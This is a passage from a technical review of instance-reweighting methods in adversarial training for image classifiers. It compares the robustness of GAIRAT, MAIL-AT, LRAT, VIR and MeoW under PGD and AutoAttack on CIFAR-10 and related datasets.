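| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.58, 47.92 (7%) | 54.91, 32.89 (40%) | 55.25, 44.22 (20%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 54.45, 51.90 (5%) | 57.09, 42.29 (26%) | 58.86, 47.10 (20%) |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 54.74, 45.94 (16%) | 61.37, 37.27 (39%) | 62.16, 41.18 (34%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.57, 24.75 (13%) | 25.74, 17.57 (32%) | 27.62, 22.44 (19%) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 23.96, 18.06 (25%) | 17.21, 12.92 (25%) | 24.32, 17.61 (28%) |

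The reversal is largest on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The weighted methods lead AT by about seven points under PGD-100, but under AutoAttack GAIRAT is nearly nine points behind AT and MAIL-AT is nearly five behind.

The table also shows why no fixed gap can serve as a warning sign. Even AT, which weights all examples equally, loses 5% of its PGD survivors in one row and 25% in another. A reweighted network has to be compared with one of the same architecture, trained on the same data with equal weights.

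On TinyImageNet, where the PGD attack had only 20 steps, GAIRAT has the same percentage gap as AT and a smaller gap in points (4.3 against 5.9), but it is by far the least robust of the three. A large gap means that PGD overestimates a network's robustness, but a network with a small gap may still have low robustness that PGD measures accurately. On CIFAR-100, too, GAIRAT was already behind AT under PGD.

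The same pattern can appear when the weights belong to classes instead of examples. On the Houston dataset, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues added two class-weighted terms to the loss. Accuracy rose from 34.20% to 52.01% under PGD-50, but only from 27.52% to 31.56% under AutoAttack. The four-point gain under AutoAttack was real, but the gap between the two scores tripled from 6.7 to 20.5 points. On their Washington dataset, almost all of the gain held up under AutoAttack, where accuracy rose from 77.77% to 89.52%. Clean accuracy also rose by almost ten points, which probably explains much of that gain. A weighted loss doesn't always produce a large gap, but the PGD score alone doesn't show whether it has.

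### Attacks that use no gradients

A query-based attack uses only the network's outputs, while PGD also uses its gradients, so the query-based attack should usually succeed less often. When it succeeds more often, the gradients must have been an unreliable guide for PGD.

Fakorede and colleagues used two such attacks on the WRN-34-10. One was Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack. The other, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the outputs for slightly perturbed copies of the image. It ran for 100 iterations with 256 samples each. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

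| | PGD-100 | Square | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 54.45 | 60.12 | 61.05 |
| GAIRAT | 57.09 | 51.97 | 52.15 |
| MAIL-AT | 58.86 | 58.34 | 59.24 |

As expected, AT is about six points more accurate under the query-based attacks than under PGD. GAIRAT, however, is five points less accurate under them. A random search that does not use the network's parameters finds adversarial examples for images on which 100 steps of PGD failed. Fakorede and colleagues say that this may indicate obfuscated gradients (another name for gradient masking), and it is hard to think of another explanation for an attack doing better with less information.

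MAIL-AT is a borderline case. Square and PGD-100 are half a point apart, and SPSA is slightly weaker than both. The comparison may also be unreliable. On both networks, the PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack figures for MAIL-AT match those of Wang, Liu and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations, so they are almost certainly the same measurements. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured their wide-network figures on a WRN-32-10, so the MAIL-AT row may combine scores from two different networks.

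Transfer from another model is the last check. The evaluator makes adversarial images on a separately trained source network and shows them to the network under test, whose gradients play no part. The procedure is:

1. Train a source network with the same architecture and standard adversarial training, using a different random seed. Perturbations made on an ordinary network are usually too weak to fool a robust one.
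2. Attack the source network with PGD and with CW, and save the perturbed test images.
3. Classify them with the weighted network and with a second equal-weight network.

Transferred images normally do less damage than a direct attack. If the weighted network is less accurate on them than under a PGD attack run directly on it, that is further evidence of masking. Testing the equal-weight network on the same images shows how much damage to expect from them. High accuracy on transferred images is weak evidence of robustness, because the weighted network may have different weaknesses from the network used to make the images.

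Fakorede and colleagues did not run a transfer attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues left out separate black-box tests, reasoning that such attacks are relatively easy to defend against. This is normally true, so it is especially informative that GAIRAT does worse under Square, a black-box attack, than under PGD.

### Do other measurements agree?

Two other papers retrained GAIRAT and ran all three attacks. With the results above, this gives three sets of accuracies, in per cent:

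| | AT: PGD | AT: CW | AT: AutoAttack | GAIRAT: PGD | GAIRAT: CW | GAIRAT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Fakorede and colleagues | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 | 54.91 | 40.95 | 32.89 |
| ResNet-18, Gao and colleagues | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| ResNet-18, Wang, Liu and colleagues | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| WRN-34-10, Fakorede and colleagues | 54.45 | 55.17 | 51.90 | 57.09 | 44.96 | 42.29 |
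| WRN-32-10, Gao and colleagues | 53.13 | 52.26 | 46.21 | 62.74 | 44.63 | 44.63 |
| WRN-32-10, Wang, Liu and colleagues | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

GAIRAT leads under PGD but trails under CW and AutoAttack in every row. The three AutoAttack figures for GAIRAT on the ResNet-18 are within one point of each other, although Wang, Liu and colleagues report 36.32% in another of their tables for what should be the same method. Hostility to GAIRAT is unlikely to explain these results, because Gang Niu and Bo Han, who co-wrote the GAIRAT paper, also co-wrote the MAIL paper and the paper by Gao and colleagues.

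Gao and colleagues' AutoAttack figure for GAIRAT on the WRN-32-10 is probably a copying error. It is identical to their CW figure, 44.63% with a standard deviation of 0.18, but in all other rows GAIRAT scores at least 2.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under CW. The CW figure agrees with those from the other two groups. If the AutoAttack figure were correct, GAIRAT would be only 1.6 points less robust than AT on this network, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues found a deficit of 8.2 points with the same architecture.

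MAIL-AT does not improve on AT under AutoAttack, but its deficit could be anywhere from almost nothing to about four points. On the ResNet-18, its AutoAttack accuracy of 44.22% is 3.7 points below the AT baseline of Fakorede and colleagues, but only 0.7 points below that of Wang, Liu and colleagues. The two baselines differ by three points despite using the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The choice of checkpoint might explain this difference, because robust overfitting sets in quickly.

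### The case for GAIRAT

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported the drop to around 40% under CW in their own appendix, for both standard adversarial training (AT) and GAIRAT. Later measurements support this for GAIRAT (40% to 46%) but not for AT, which kept 50% to 52%. The appendix doesn't mention any difference between the two methods, though that difference proved important. Robust overfitting could have lowered their AT figure, since their plots follow training to the end.

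In their conclusion, they reply more generally that GAIRAT trains on PGD and defends well against it, and that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to stop all existing attacks. They quote earlier advice to train on adversarial images from every known attack, and suggest doing this efficiently as future work.

This isn't a good reply here, because CW and AutoAttack search the same neighbourhood as PGD, which is just a way to estimate the worst loss there. It would be a good reply if the other attacks allowed larger perturbations or measured them differently. Standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, and it loses less than four points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-100 on a ResNet-18. Both methods have the same mismatch between training and test attacks, so the mismatch can't explain the difference between them.

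That leaves the figure of 59% under AutoAttack for the model with extra training images, which seems to contradict everything above. The model, called GAIR-RST, is a WRN-28-10, and the extra images number 500,000. Its loss for one example is

CE(x, y) + β [ ω KL_PGD + (1 − ω) KL_CW ]

where CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image and β is a constant. KL_PGD and KL_CW measure how far the network's prediction changes when PGD or CW perturbs the image. The weight ω comes from GAIRAT's tanh formula.

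The two coefficients in the bracket always add up to one, so a guarded image, with ω near zero, still has its full share of the loss. The value of ω only determines which attack perturbs the image. GAIR-RST therefore doesn't reweight examples against each other as GAIRAT does, and it also trains on the CW attack, so good results for GAIR-RST would not be evidence about GAIRAT.

The change to the loss also added little. GAIR-RST reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for robust self-training (RST), the method it modifies, which used the same additional images and architecture. That is a difference of 11 images in a test set of 10,000. GAIR-RST's clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 89.36% against 89.69%. Two other methods with the same data and architecture scored 60.04% and 62.60%. GAIR-RST scored higher than GAIRAT because of the extra data, which the GAIRAT models were trained without.

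### Why the accuracy falls

Researchers have offered three explanations for these results.

Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT's gain under PGD comes from obfuscated, or masked, gradients. If so, changing the attack's loss should sharply lower GAIRAT's accuracy, and attacks that don't use gradients should succeed more often than PGD. Both happened, and multiplying the logits by ten also lowered its accuracy. Masking almost certainly inflates GAIRAT's PGD score. Masking hides adversarial images from an attack but doesn't create them, so masking alone would leave GAIRAT level with AT once AutoAttack found the hidden images. GAIRAT, however, ends up 8 to 16 points below AT in every comparison except the doubtful one.

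Gao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy under CW to the weights. Which images are vulnerable depends on the attack, so weights computed with PGD may be too low for images that are vulnerable to CW. If so, training with CW should restore accuracy under CW, and weights that don't depend on an attack should not cause the drop.

Neither prediction fits the results well. When Gao and colleagues used CW in GAIRAT's training, accuracy under CW dropped just as before. They take this to mean that GAIRAT's weight function only suits PGD, which keeps their account consistent with the result but makes the account harder to test. The second prediction fails more clearly. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a version of MAIL-AT with the natural margin, which uses only the clean image, so the weights did not depend on the attack. Its accuracy was still about 11 points lower under AutoAttack (44.25%)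 than under PGD-100 (55.00%). Both figures were almost the same as with the adversarial margin.

**Neglected examples.** Fakorede and colleagues think that the weights reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too much, so the network becomes less robust on images that it could have learned to classify correctly under attack. If they are right, the weights cause a real loss of robustness, which masking would not, and the loss should be smaller when every image keeps a substantial part of its training signal.

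Several results from Wang, Liu and colleagues fit this. Adding the step-count weights to TRADES, where they affect only the clean loss, lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 48.10% to 44.40%. Adding them to MART, where they affect only part of the loss on the perturbed image, lowered it from 48.40% to 46.00%. GAIRAT, which weights the entire loss, fell much further below its baseline. MAIL-TRADES, whose weights are far more even than those of MAIL-AT, reached 50.60%, 2.5 points above plain TRADES. These methods differ in more than their weights, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

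Giving easy images low weights could also cause the masking. The small logit margins that Kanai and colleagues found on these images may also send PGD in a poor direction. If so, the low weights would both reduce the model's real robustness and keep PGD from revealing the drop.

The trouble with the explanation is that uneven weights don't always do the same damage. MAIL-AT's weights are about as uneven as GAIRAT's, at least in the invented batches used earlier, yet it keeps 11 points more accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang, Liu and colleagues would say that κ puts some vulnerable images in its safest category. An ablation by Fakorede and colleagues raises another possibility. They trained a ResNet-18 with two different weights:

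- One weight depends on clean confidence. It is α exp(−γ p_y), where p_y is the probability of the true class on the clean image, and α and γ are constants (this α has nothing to do with the logit scale).
- The other is the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image.

The confidence weight, which is computed without any attack, raised PGD-100 accuracy from 51.58% to 54.50% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.92% to 45.48%. GAIRAT changes both scores in the same directions, but by larger amounts. The KL weight left both scores practically unchanged, even though it depends on the training attack.

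Both weights neglect safe images. To see how they differ, take three images in a three-class problem: a guarded one, whose true-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 under attack, the cat from earlier, which falls from 0.665 to 0.331, and one that the network already gets wrong, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the top wrong class rises from 0.80 to 0.90. With γ = 10, the value in their full method, the weights relative to the guarded image are:

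| | Guarded | Cat | Already misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weight | 1 | 17 | 4,900 |
| KL weight | 1 | 14 | 2.7 |

The two weights are almost the same for the guarded image and for the cat, but the confidence weight is much larger for the misclassified image. GAIRAT and MAIL-AT also give their largest weights to misclassified images. The harm may therefore come less from neglecting safe images than from concentrating on images that the network can't learn to defend. This is a guess, because the three images are invented and Fakorede and colleagues did not set out to test the idea.

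One could separate the two with fairly little compute by calculating GAIRAT's weights as usual in each batch and then assigning them to the images at random. This keeps the effective sample size the same but favours no kind of image. If AutoAttack accuracy returns to the level of AT, the harm comes from which images the weights favour. If it stays low, uneven weights are harmful regardless of which images receive them. A further run could give a weight of one to images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation and leave the other weights unchanged. If that run recovers most of the lost accuracy, the misclassified images are the main problem.

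## Keeping the down-weighted examples in training

If GAIRAT and MAIL-AT lose robustness because they give almost no weight to images that look safe, the obvious fix is to keep the weights but stop them from falling so low. Several methods do this, usually with a weight floor, and they mostly avoid the large drops in robustness under AutoAttack. It is less clear whether they do better than equal weights.

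### Sharing weight between an image and its perturbed copies

Gao and colleagues had found that PGD and CW expose different images as vulnerable, so they did not want a trainer to drop an image because it was safe from one attack. Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), perturbs each image once with every attack in a chosen set and gives each copy its own weight. If those weights add up to less than a constant C, the clean image receives the difference:

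min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ { [C − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ]₊ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ℓ(f(x̃ᵢⱼ), yᵢ) }

The index j runs over the attacks, x̃ᵢⱼ is the copy of image i that attack j produced, and [a]₊ equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Gao and colleagues used PGD and CW, with C = 0.1. They weighted the PGD copy by 2√(1 − p_y) and the CW copy by 2√(1 − PM), where p_y is the true class's probability on that copy and PM is the probabilistic margin.

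Take a guarded image whose true class keeps a probability of 0.9998 under both attacks, with 0.0001 for the strongest wrong class. The PGD copy's weight is 2√0.0002 = 0.028 and the CW copy's is 2√0.0003 = 0.035. Together they fall 0.037 short of C, so the clean image gets a weight of 0.037. The same calculation for two less extreme images, again assuming that both attacks produce the same probabilities, gives:

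| | PGD copy | CW copy | Clean image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded, p_y = 0.9998 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Guarded, p_y = 0.90, top wrong class 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.43 |
| The perturbed cat | 1.64 | 2.21 | 0 | 3.84 |

The floor almost never applies. For the two weights to add up to less than 0.1, the true class needs a probability above roughly 0.9995 on both copies, which requires a logit margin of nearly 8 or more. Kanai and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.66 on perturbed training images for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training (AT). Even when the floor applies, it multiplies the loss of an image that the network already classifies almost perfectly, so the gradient is tiny.

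LRAT weights images more evenly than GAIRAT, mainly because of the square root. The cat's total weight is only 2.7 times that of the guarded image with p_y = 0.90, whereas GAIRAT's weights can differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Gao and colleagues describe LRAT as having no global reweighting, meaning that images don't compete with each other for weight, but the totals in the table differ, which contradicts this. The totals would be equal if C were at least 4.83, the largest total that the two copies can reach, but Gao and colleagues tried only 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

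They reported these accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

LRAT gains 1.85 points under PGD and 0.03 points under AutoAttack, or three images out of 10,000. Gao and colleagues made six further comparisons: one on a WRN-32-10, one on SVHN, and four with LRAT added to TRADES, on two networks at two checkpoints each. In these six, the differences under AutoAttack range from −0.19 to +0.09 points, and the average over all seven comparisons is zero. Gao and colleagues admit that the improvement under AutoAttack is minor, and attribute this to AutoAttack not being part of the training.

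The gains under PGD and CW are larger, but LRAT trains on both attacks and AT only on PGD. A run with equal weights on both copies would separate the benefit of the weights from that of the second attack, and the ablation doesn't include one. It does include these runs, all with LRAT's weights:

| Training copies | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 52.66 | 49.20 | 47.72 |
| CW only | 50.57 | 51.13 | 47.81 |
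| Both, no floor | 53.52 | 50.71 | 47.80 |
| Both, clean image as floor | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| Both, PGD copy as floor | 53.33 | 50.60 | 48.90 |

Compared with AT, the PGD-only run gains 1.5 points under PGD and loses 0.85 under AutoAttack, which is GAIRAT's pattern on a small scale. The CW-only run gains 1.4 points over AT under CW, whereas GAIRAT's accuracy under CW collapsed when it trained on CW. This is further evidence that a mismatch between attacks wasn't GAIRAT's main problem.

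The floor appears to add about one point under AutoAttack, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it is useful against unseen attacks. This gain is hard to explain, because the term is nearly always zero. Perhaps their code applies the constant differently from the formula. In their appendix, they say that the term in the main experiments combined the clean image's loss with the PGD copy's, which doesn't match the objective in the ablation. The gain could also be variation between training runs. They tested each method with five random seeds, but it isn't clear whether they retrained the network each time or only repeated the attack.

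### Two scores and a floor

Fakorede and colleagues built vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) from the confidence weight and the KL weight whose separate effects they had measured. VIR multiplies the two and adds a floor β:

w = a · exp(−γ p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃)) + β

The constants a, γ and β are 7, 10 and 0.007 in VIR-AT, the version built on standard adversarial training. In VIR-TRADES they are 8, 3 and 1.6. The trainer treats the weight as a constant, so no gradient flows through the KL divergence inside it. All weights are one for the first 75 of 115 epochs.

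A floor of 0.007 looks negligible, but the product it is added to can be far smaller. These are the weights for the three images used earlier to compare the two scores:

| | Guarded | Cat | Already misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIR-AT without the floor | 0.000009 | 0.0022 | 0.114 |
| VIR-AT | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.121 |
| VIR-TRADES | 1.61 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

The floor reduces the ratio of the misclassified image's weight to the guarded image's from about 13,000 to 17. In a batch with seven images like the guarded one, two like the cat and one like the misclassified one, the floor raises the guarded images' share of the total weight from 0.05% to 26%.

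The ablation on a ResNet-18 gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Weight | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (AT) | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| Confidence score only | 54.50 | 49.61 | 45.48 |
| KL divergence only | 51.17 | 51.90 | 47.95 |
| Product, β = 0 | 57.20 | 51.25 | 47.32 |
| Product, β = 0.007 (VIR-AT) | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |
| Product, β = 0.1 | 53.52 | 52.20 | 48.17 |

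The confidence score alone lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points, and multiplying it by the KL divergence recovers most of that drop. This is probably because the attack can't much change the network's prediction for an image it already gets wrong, so that image's KL divergence is small. Among the invented images, the misclassified one has about 290 times the cat's weight under the confidence score and 53 times under the product. This fits the suspicion that GAIRAT does harm partly by concentrating on images the network can't learn to defend.

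The floor of 0.007 adds another 0.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Raising it to 0.1 makes the weights much more even and lowers PGD accuracy by 2.9 points, but AutoAttack accuracy stays the same, so those 2.9 points gave no protection against a stronger attack. Similarly, increasing the constant a from 1 to 8, which makes the weights less even, raises PGD accuracy from 54.38% to 56.68% but lowers AutoAttack accuracy from 48.25% to 48.02%.

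### Does VIR-AT beat equal weights?

Fakorede and colleagues compared VIR-AT with AT in six settings. The last one adds 20 million generated images to the training set:

| | AT: PGD | VIR-AT: PGD | AT: AutoAttack | VIR-AT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.58 | 56.42 | 47.92 | 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 54.45 | 59.82 | 51.90 | 51.94 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 54.74 | 61.52 | 45.94 | 45.91 |
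| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.57 | 32.06 | 24.75 | 24.73 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 23.96 | 26.65 | 18.06 | 18.42 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images, WRN-28-10 | 66.23 | 67.98 | 62.42 | 62.95 |

The gains run from about two to seven points under PGD, but under AutoAttack four of the six differences are 0.3 points or less, and two of those are slightly negative. The 0.29-point gain in the first row is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.35 over four runs. The last two gains are small but exceed the reported spread, so they may be real. Unlike GAIRAT, VIR-AT does not lose robustness, and it was slightly more accurate than AT under the query-based attacks Square and SPSA, but someone who already trains with equal weights has little reason to switch.

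Even this comparison is flawed, because the published algorithm adds up the weighted losses without dividing by the sum of the weights. In the batch of ten above, the average weight is 0.019, so the gradient of the loss becomes about 50 times smaller when the burn-in ends, just after the learning rate has dropped by a factor of ten. With much smaller steps, the network stays closer to the one that equal weights had produced by epoch 75. This could partly explain why VIR-AT keeps its AutoAttack accuracy, and it could also limit robust overfitting. Some of the apparent effect of the weighting may therefore come from a lower effective learning rate.

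### The larger gain with TRADES

VIR-TRADES looks much better. On the ResNet-18, it reaches 51.03% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.32% for TRADES, and the standard deviations are below 0.2. The 2.7-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but it might come from the size of the weights.

TRADES adds a KL term to the clean loss, and VIR weights that term:

CE(x, y) + c · w · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̃))

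In the baseline, c is 4 and w is 1, so the KL term has a coefficient of 4. In VIR-TRADES, c is 5 and w is at least 1.6, so the coefficient is at least 8. For the three invented images it is 8.0, 9.3 and 9.3. VIR-TRADES thus treats these images almost equally, much like plain TRADES with a coefficient twice as large. In TRADES, this coefficient sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness, and VIR-TRADES had lower clean accuracy than the baseline (82.03% against 83.56%).

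One run in the paper's appendix comes close to testing this. With a = 1 and the other constants unchanged, the weights of the three images are 1.60, 1.63 and 1.63, so almost no reweighting remains. That network still reached 50.08% under AutoAttack, which is 1.8 points of the 2.7-point gain. Weight differences of 2% are unlikely to have produced most of the gain.

The remaining point is also doubtful, because the chosen setting was the best of those listed. Neighbouring settings gave lower accuracy, 50.52% with a = 7 and 50.34% with γ = 4. Fakorede and colleagues say only that they chose the constants heuristically. If they compared settings on the test images, part of the last half point comes from picking the best result.

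The other results mostly fit this explanation. On the WRN-34-10, where the baseline's coefficient is 6, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. On SVHN, AutoAttack accuracy rises by 4.4 points and clean accuracy falls by 2.9. On TinyImageNet, however, both scores rise by about two points. A larger coefficient wouldn't normally raise both, so the weights may have helped there.

A control run would settle the matter:

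1. Train VIR-TRADES and record the average weight in each epoch after the burn-in.
2. Go back to the checkpoint from the end of the burn-in and continue with equal weights, setting every weight in an epoch to the recorded average.
3. Compare the two networks' clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy.

If the equal-weight network also reaches about 51%, the entire gain came from the larger coefficient rather than the instance weights. Another test is to change VIR instead, by dividing its weights by their average and setting c to 4. In either case, the baseline's c should be tuned, because it is unfair to compare a method with four tuned constants to TRADES with one fixed value.

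A later method from the same group uses no instance weights. Fakorede and colleagues (2024) added a regulariser that widens the gap between the true class's probability and the others on perturbed images that the network classifies correctly. This raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 47.95% to 49.56% for AT and from 48.96% to 50.80% for TRADES. The gain for AT is several times that of VIR-AT. The paper's TRADES baseline is also 0.64 points higher than the VIR paper's, after changes to the learning rate and weight decay. A gain of under one point therefore means little unless both networks were trained with the same code and settings.

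### Favouring typical images

All the methods so far favour vulnerable images, but to different degrees. Other researchers give less weight to some of the images that GAIRAT favours. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) notes that the ideas behind such methods sometimes conflict. For example, MART concentrates on examples that friendly adversarial training is designed to avoid.

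The case for reversing the direction is based on memorisation. The memorisation value of a training image is the probability that a network trained with it classifies it correctly, minus the probability for a network trained without it. When the value is high, the rest of the training set doesn't help with the image, so the network can only memorise its label. About 40% of CIFAR-100 images have a value above 0.15, and researchers call them atypical.

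Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 until it fitted nearly all the atypical images and most of their perturbed versions. On atypical test images, clean accuracy slowly rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%. Training on atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical test images, from 92% clean and 52% robust for a network trained without any atypical images to 85% and 44% for one trained with all of them. The researchers attribute this harm to atypical images that look like members of another class, such as a plate that resembles an apple.

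Benign adversarial training lowers an image's weight only if the image has a high memorisation value and the network misclassifies its perturbed version. The weight is then exp(−aq), where q is the probability of the most likely wrong class and a is 1 or 2. Since q can't exceed one, the formula keeps this weight at or above e⁻², about 0.135. Every other image keeps a weight of one, and the trainer divides the total weighted loss by the sum of the weights.

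This, together with an extra loss that separates the classes, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.9% to about 59.4%, while accuracy under PGD stayed at about 27.4%. Xu and colleagues concede that the method hardly improves robustness over the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training. They fairly describe it as a better trade-off between the two accuracies.

Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, claim gains in robustness as well. Their method, MeoW, avoids computing memorisation values, which requires training many networks. It maintains a codebook of 2,048 vectors that follow the network's internal features during training. An image whose features lie at a distance d from the nearest vector counts as more typical the smaller d is. MeoW then uses two opposite weights:

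- The perturbed image gets exp(−d/10), so atypical images count for less.
- The clean image gets exp(d/10), so atypical images count for more.

The reasoning is that rare images help a network to recognise other rare images, as long as nobody asks it to be robust on them. The perturbed copy's lost influence partly goes to the clean image, much as LRAT intended. On a WRN-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Hong and Zhao measured these accuracies, in per cent:

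| | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.07 | 55.72 | 52.51 |
| AT with MeoW | 87.03 | 57.73 | 53.92 |
| TRADES | 84.37 | 55.93 | 53.00 |
| TRADES with MeoW | 85.07 | 58.72 | 55.60 |

Most of MeoW's gain under PGD remains under AutoAttack, unlike the gains of VIR-AT and LRAT. GAIRAT and MAIL, retrained with the same settings, again had much lower accuracy than AT under AutoAttack. MeoW also nearly removed robust overfitting on a smaller network, where accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 0.5 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 7.5 points for AT.

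This is the best result for instance weights so far, but it should be read with some caution. The AT version of MeoW gives a fifth of the loss to clean images, while plain AT gives them none, so the two methods differ in more than the weights. TRADES is a better comparison because it already has a clean loss. If the trainer uses the weights as written, they shift the balance towards the clean loss. At d = 2, for example, the KL term's coefficient of 6 shrinks to the equivalent of 4. The scale of the weights therefore probably reduces MeoW's robustness, whereas in VIR-TRADES it probably inflated the gain.

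Zhang, Hong and Zhao describe the codebook's vectors as prototypes of typical images, but they update the codebook only with features of images that the network misclassifies, so the method might work for a different reason from the one they give. They picked the best checkpoint separately for each attack, so the PGD and AutoAttack scores in one row of a table may belong to different networks. Nobody had designed an attack against MeoW itself, a task they left for future work.

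More recent papers use weights for narrower purposes. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) gives each image a score for background bias and uses it to adjust parts of the training loss. Its ablation changes only the weights, a control that the VIR comparison lacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.99% with fixed weights, 53.73% with one weight per class, and 54.56% with one weight per image. The scores vary a good deal within a class, which would explain why class weights do less well than image weights. Because these weights correct for background bias, the result doesn't show whether favouring vulnerable images would help.

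*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) applies weights when a small network learns from a larger robust one. Moderate weighting towards clean images raises clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, but too much substantially lowers accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir found that reducing the weight of extreme outliers raised a CIFAR-100 score for resistance to random perturbations from 63.98% to 67.12%. This gain is little evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

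### Settings for a reweighted run

Anyone who still wants to favour some images has to make four choices that can affect the result as much as the weighting formula does.

A floor only makes sense relative to the average weight. VIR-AT uses 0.007 and VIR-TRADES 1.6, and neither number means anything without the scale of the rest. A simple way to fix this is to divide the raw weights by their average, call the result u, and use

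w = ρ + (1 − ρ)u

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. Every image then keeps at least a share ρ of the weight it would have under AT. For the earlier batch with GAIRAT's tanh weights, ρ = 0.5 raises the seven guarded images from 0.002% of the total weight to 35%, and the effective sample size from 2.8 to 6.1. No experiment described here tested this formula on GAIRAT, so 0.5 is a starting point rather than a recommendation. In VIR-AT, floors of 0.007 and 0.1 gave the same AutoAttack accuracy, which suggests that the exact value matters less than having one.

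The formula also keeps the weights normalised, since w averages one whenever u does. With a loss like that of TRADES, the trainer should normalise the weights on the KL term separately, so that the coefficient c means the same as in the baseline. A running average over recent batches works better than the average of a single small batch, which makes an image's weight depend heavily on the other images in the batch.

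VIR and GAIRAT both train with equal weights during the burn-in, which lasts until the first cut in the learning rate. For a fair comparison, one can save the network at that point and continue training it twice, once with the weights and once without. On VIR's schedule, the second branch takes 40 epochs, instead of the 115 needed to train from scratch. Both branches share the same initialisation and history, which removes much of the variation between runs. Repeating this with three or four seeds gives a usable estimate of the variation that remains.

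The last choice is which checkpoint and constants to use, and PGD accuracy is a bad criterion for it. Gao and colleagues chose LRAT's constants by robustness to PGD. In VIR-AT's ablations, moving to the setting with the higher PGD score usually left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged or lowered it. With VIR-TRADES the two scores mostly rose and fell together, but nobody can know in advance which case applies. Selecting by PGD can therefore pick a network whose robustness PGD overestimates. It is safer to hold out some training images, count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both PGD and CW, and then run AutoAttack on the few best candidates. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a loss as large as GAIRAT's, but confirming a half-point gain requires the full test set and several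 training runs.

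## Weighting for the worst-off examples and classes

The methods described so far give some images more weight to raise average robust accuracy over the whole test set. For some purposes, the average is the wrong target. An attacker who can choose which images to attack will choose those on which the network is least robust, and someone who needs a network to recognise cats gains little from its high accuracy on ships. In such cases, unequal weights are the obvious tool, and a small drop in average accuracy may be acceptable.

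### Weights from a worst-case objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst mixture of training examples within some limit, instead of the mixture that happens to be in the training set. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, use it to replace hand-designed weight formulas. Suppose an opponent sees the losses ℓᵢ on n perturbed images and chooses the instance weights, here scaled to add up to one, so as to maximise

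Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σᵢ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

The second sum is the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. It is zero when all the weights are equal and reaches log n when one example has all the weight. The constant τ (unrelated to the softmax temperature used earlier) controls how strongly uneven weights are penalized. At τ = 0, the opponent would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, which makes training unstable.

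At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another can't improve the total, so the derivative ℓᵢ − τ log(n wᵢ) − τ must be the same for every i. Solving for the weights gives

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

For four examples with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3, the shares are:

| | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
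| τ = 5 | 20% | 21% | 24% | 35% |
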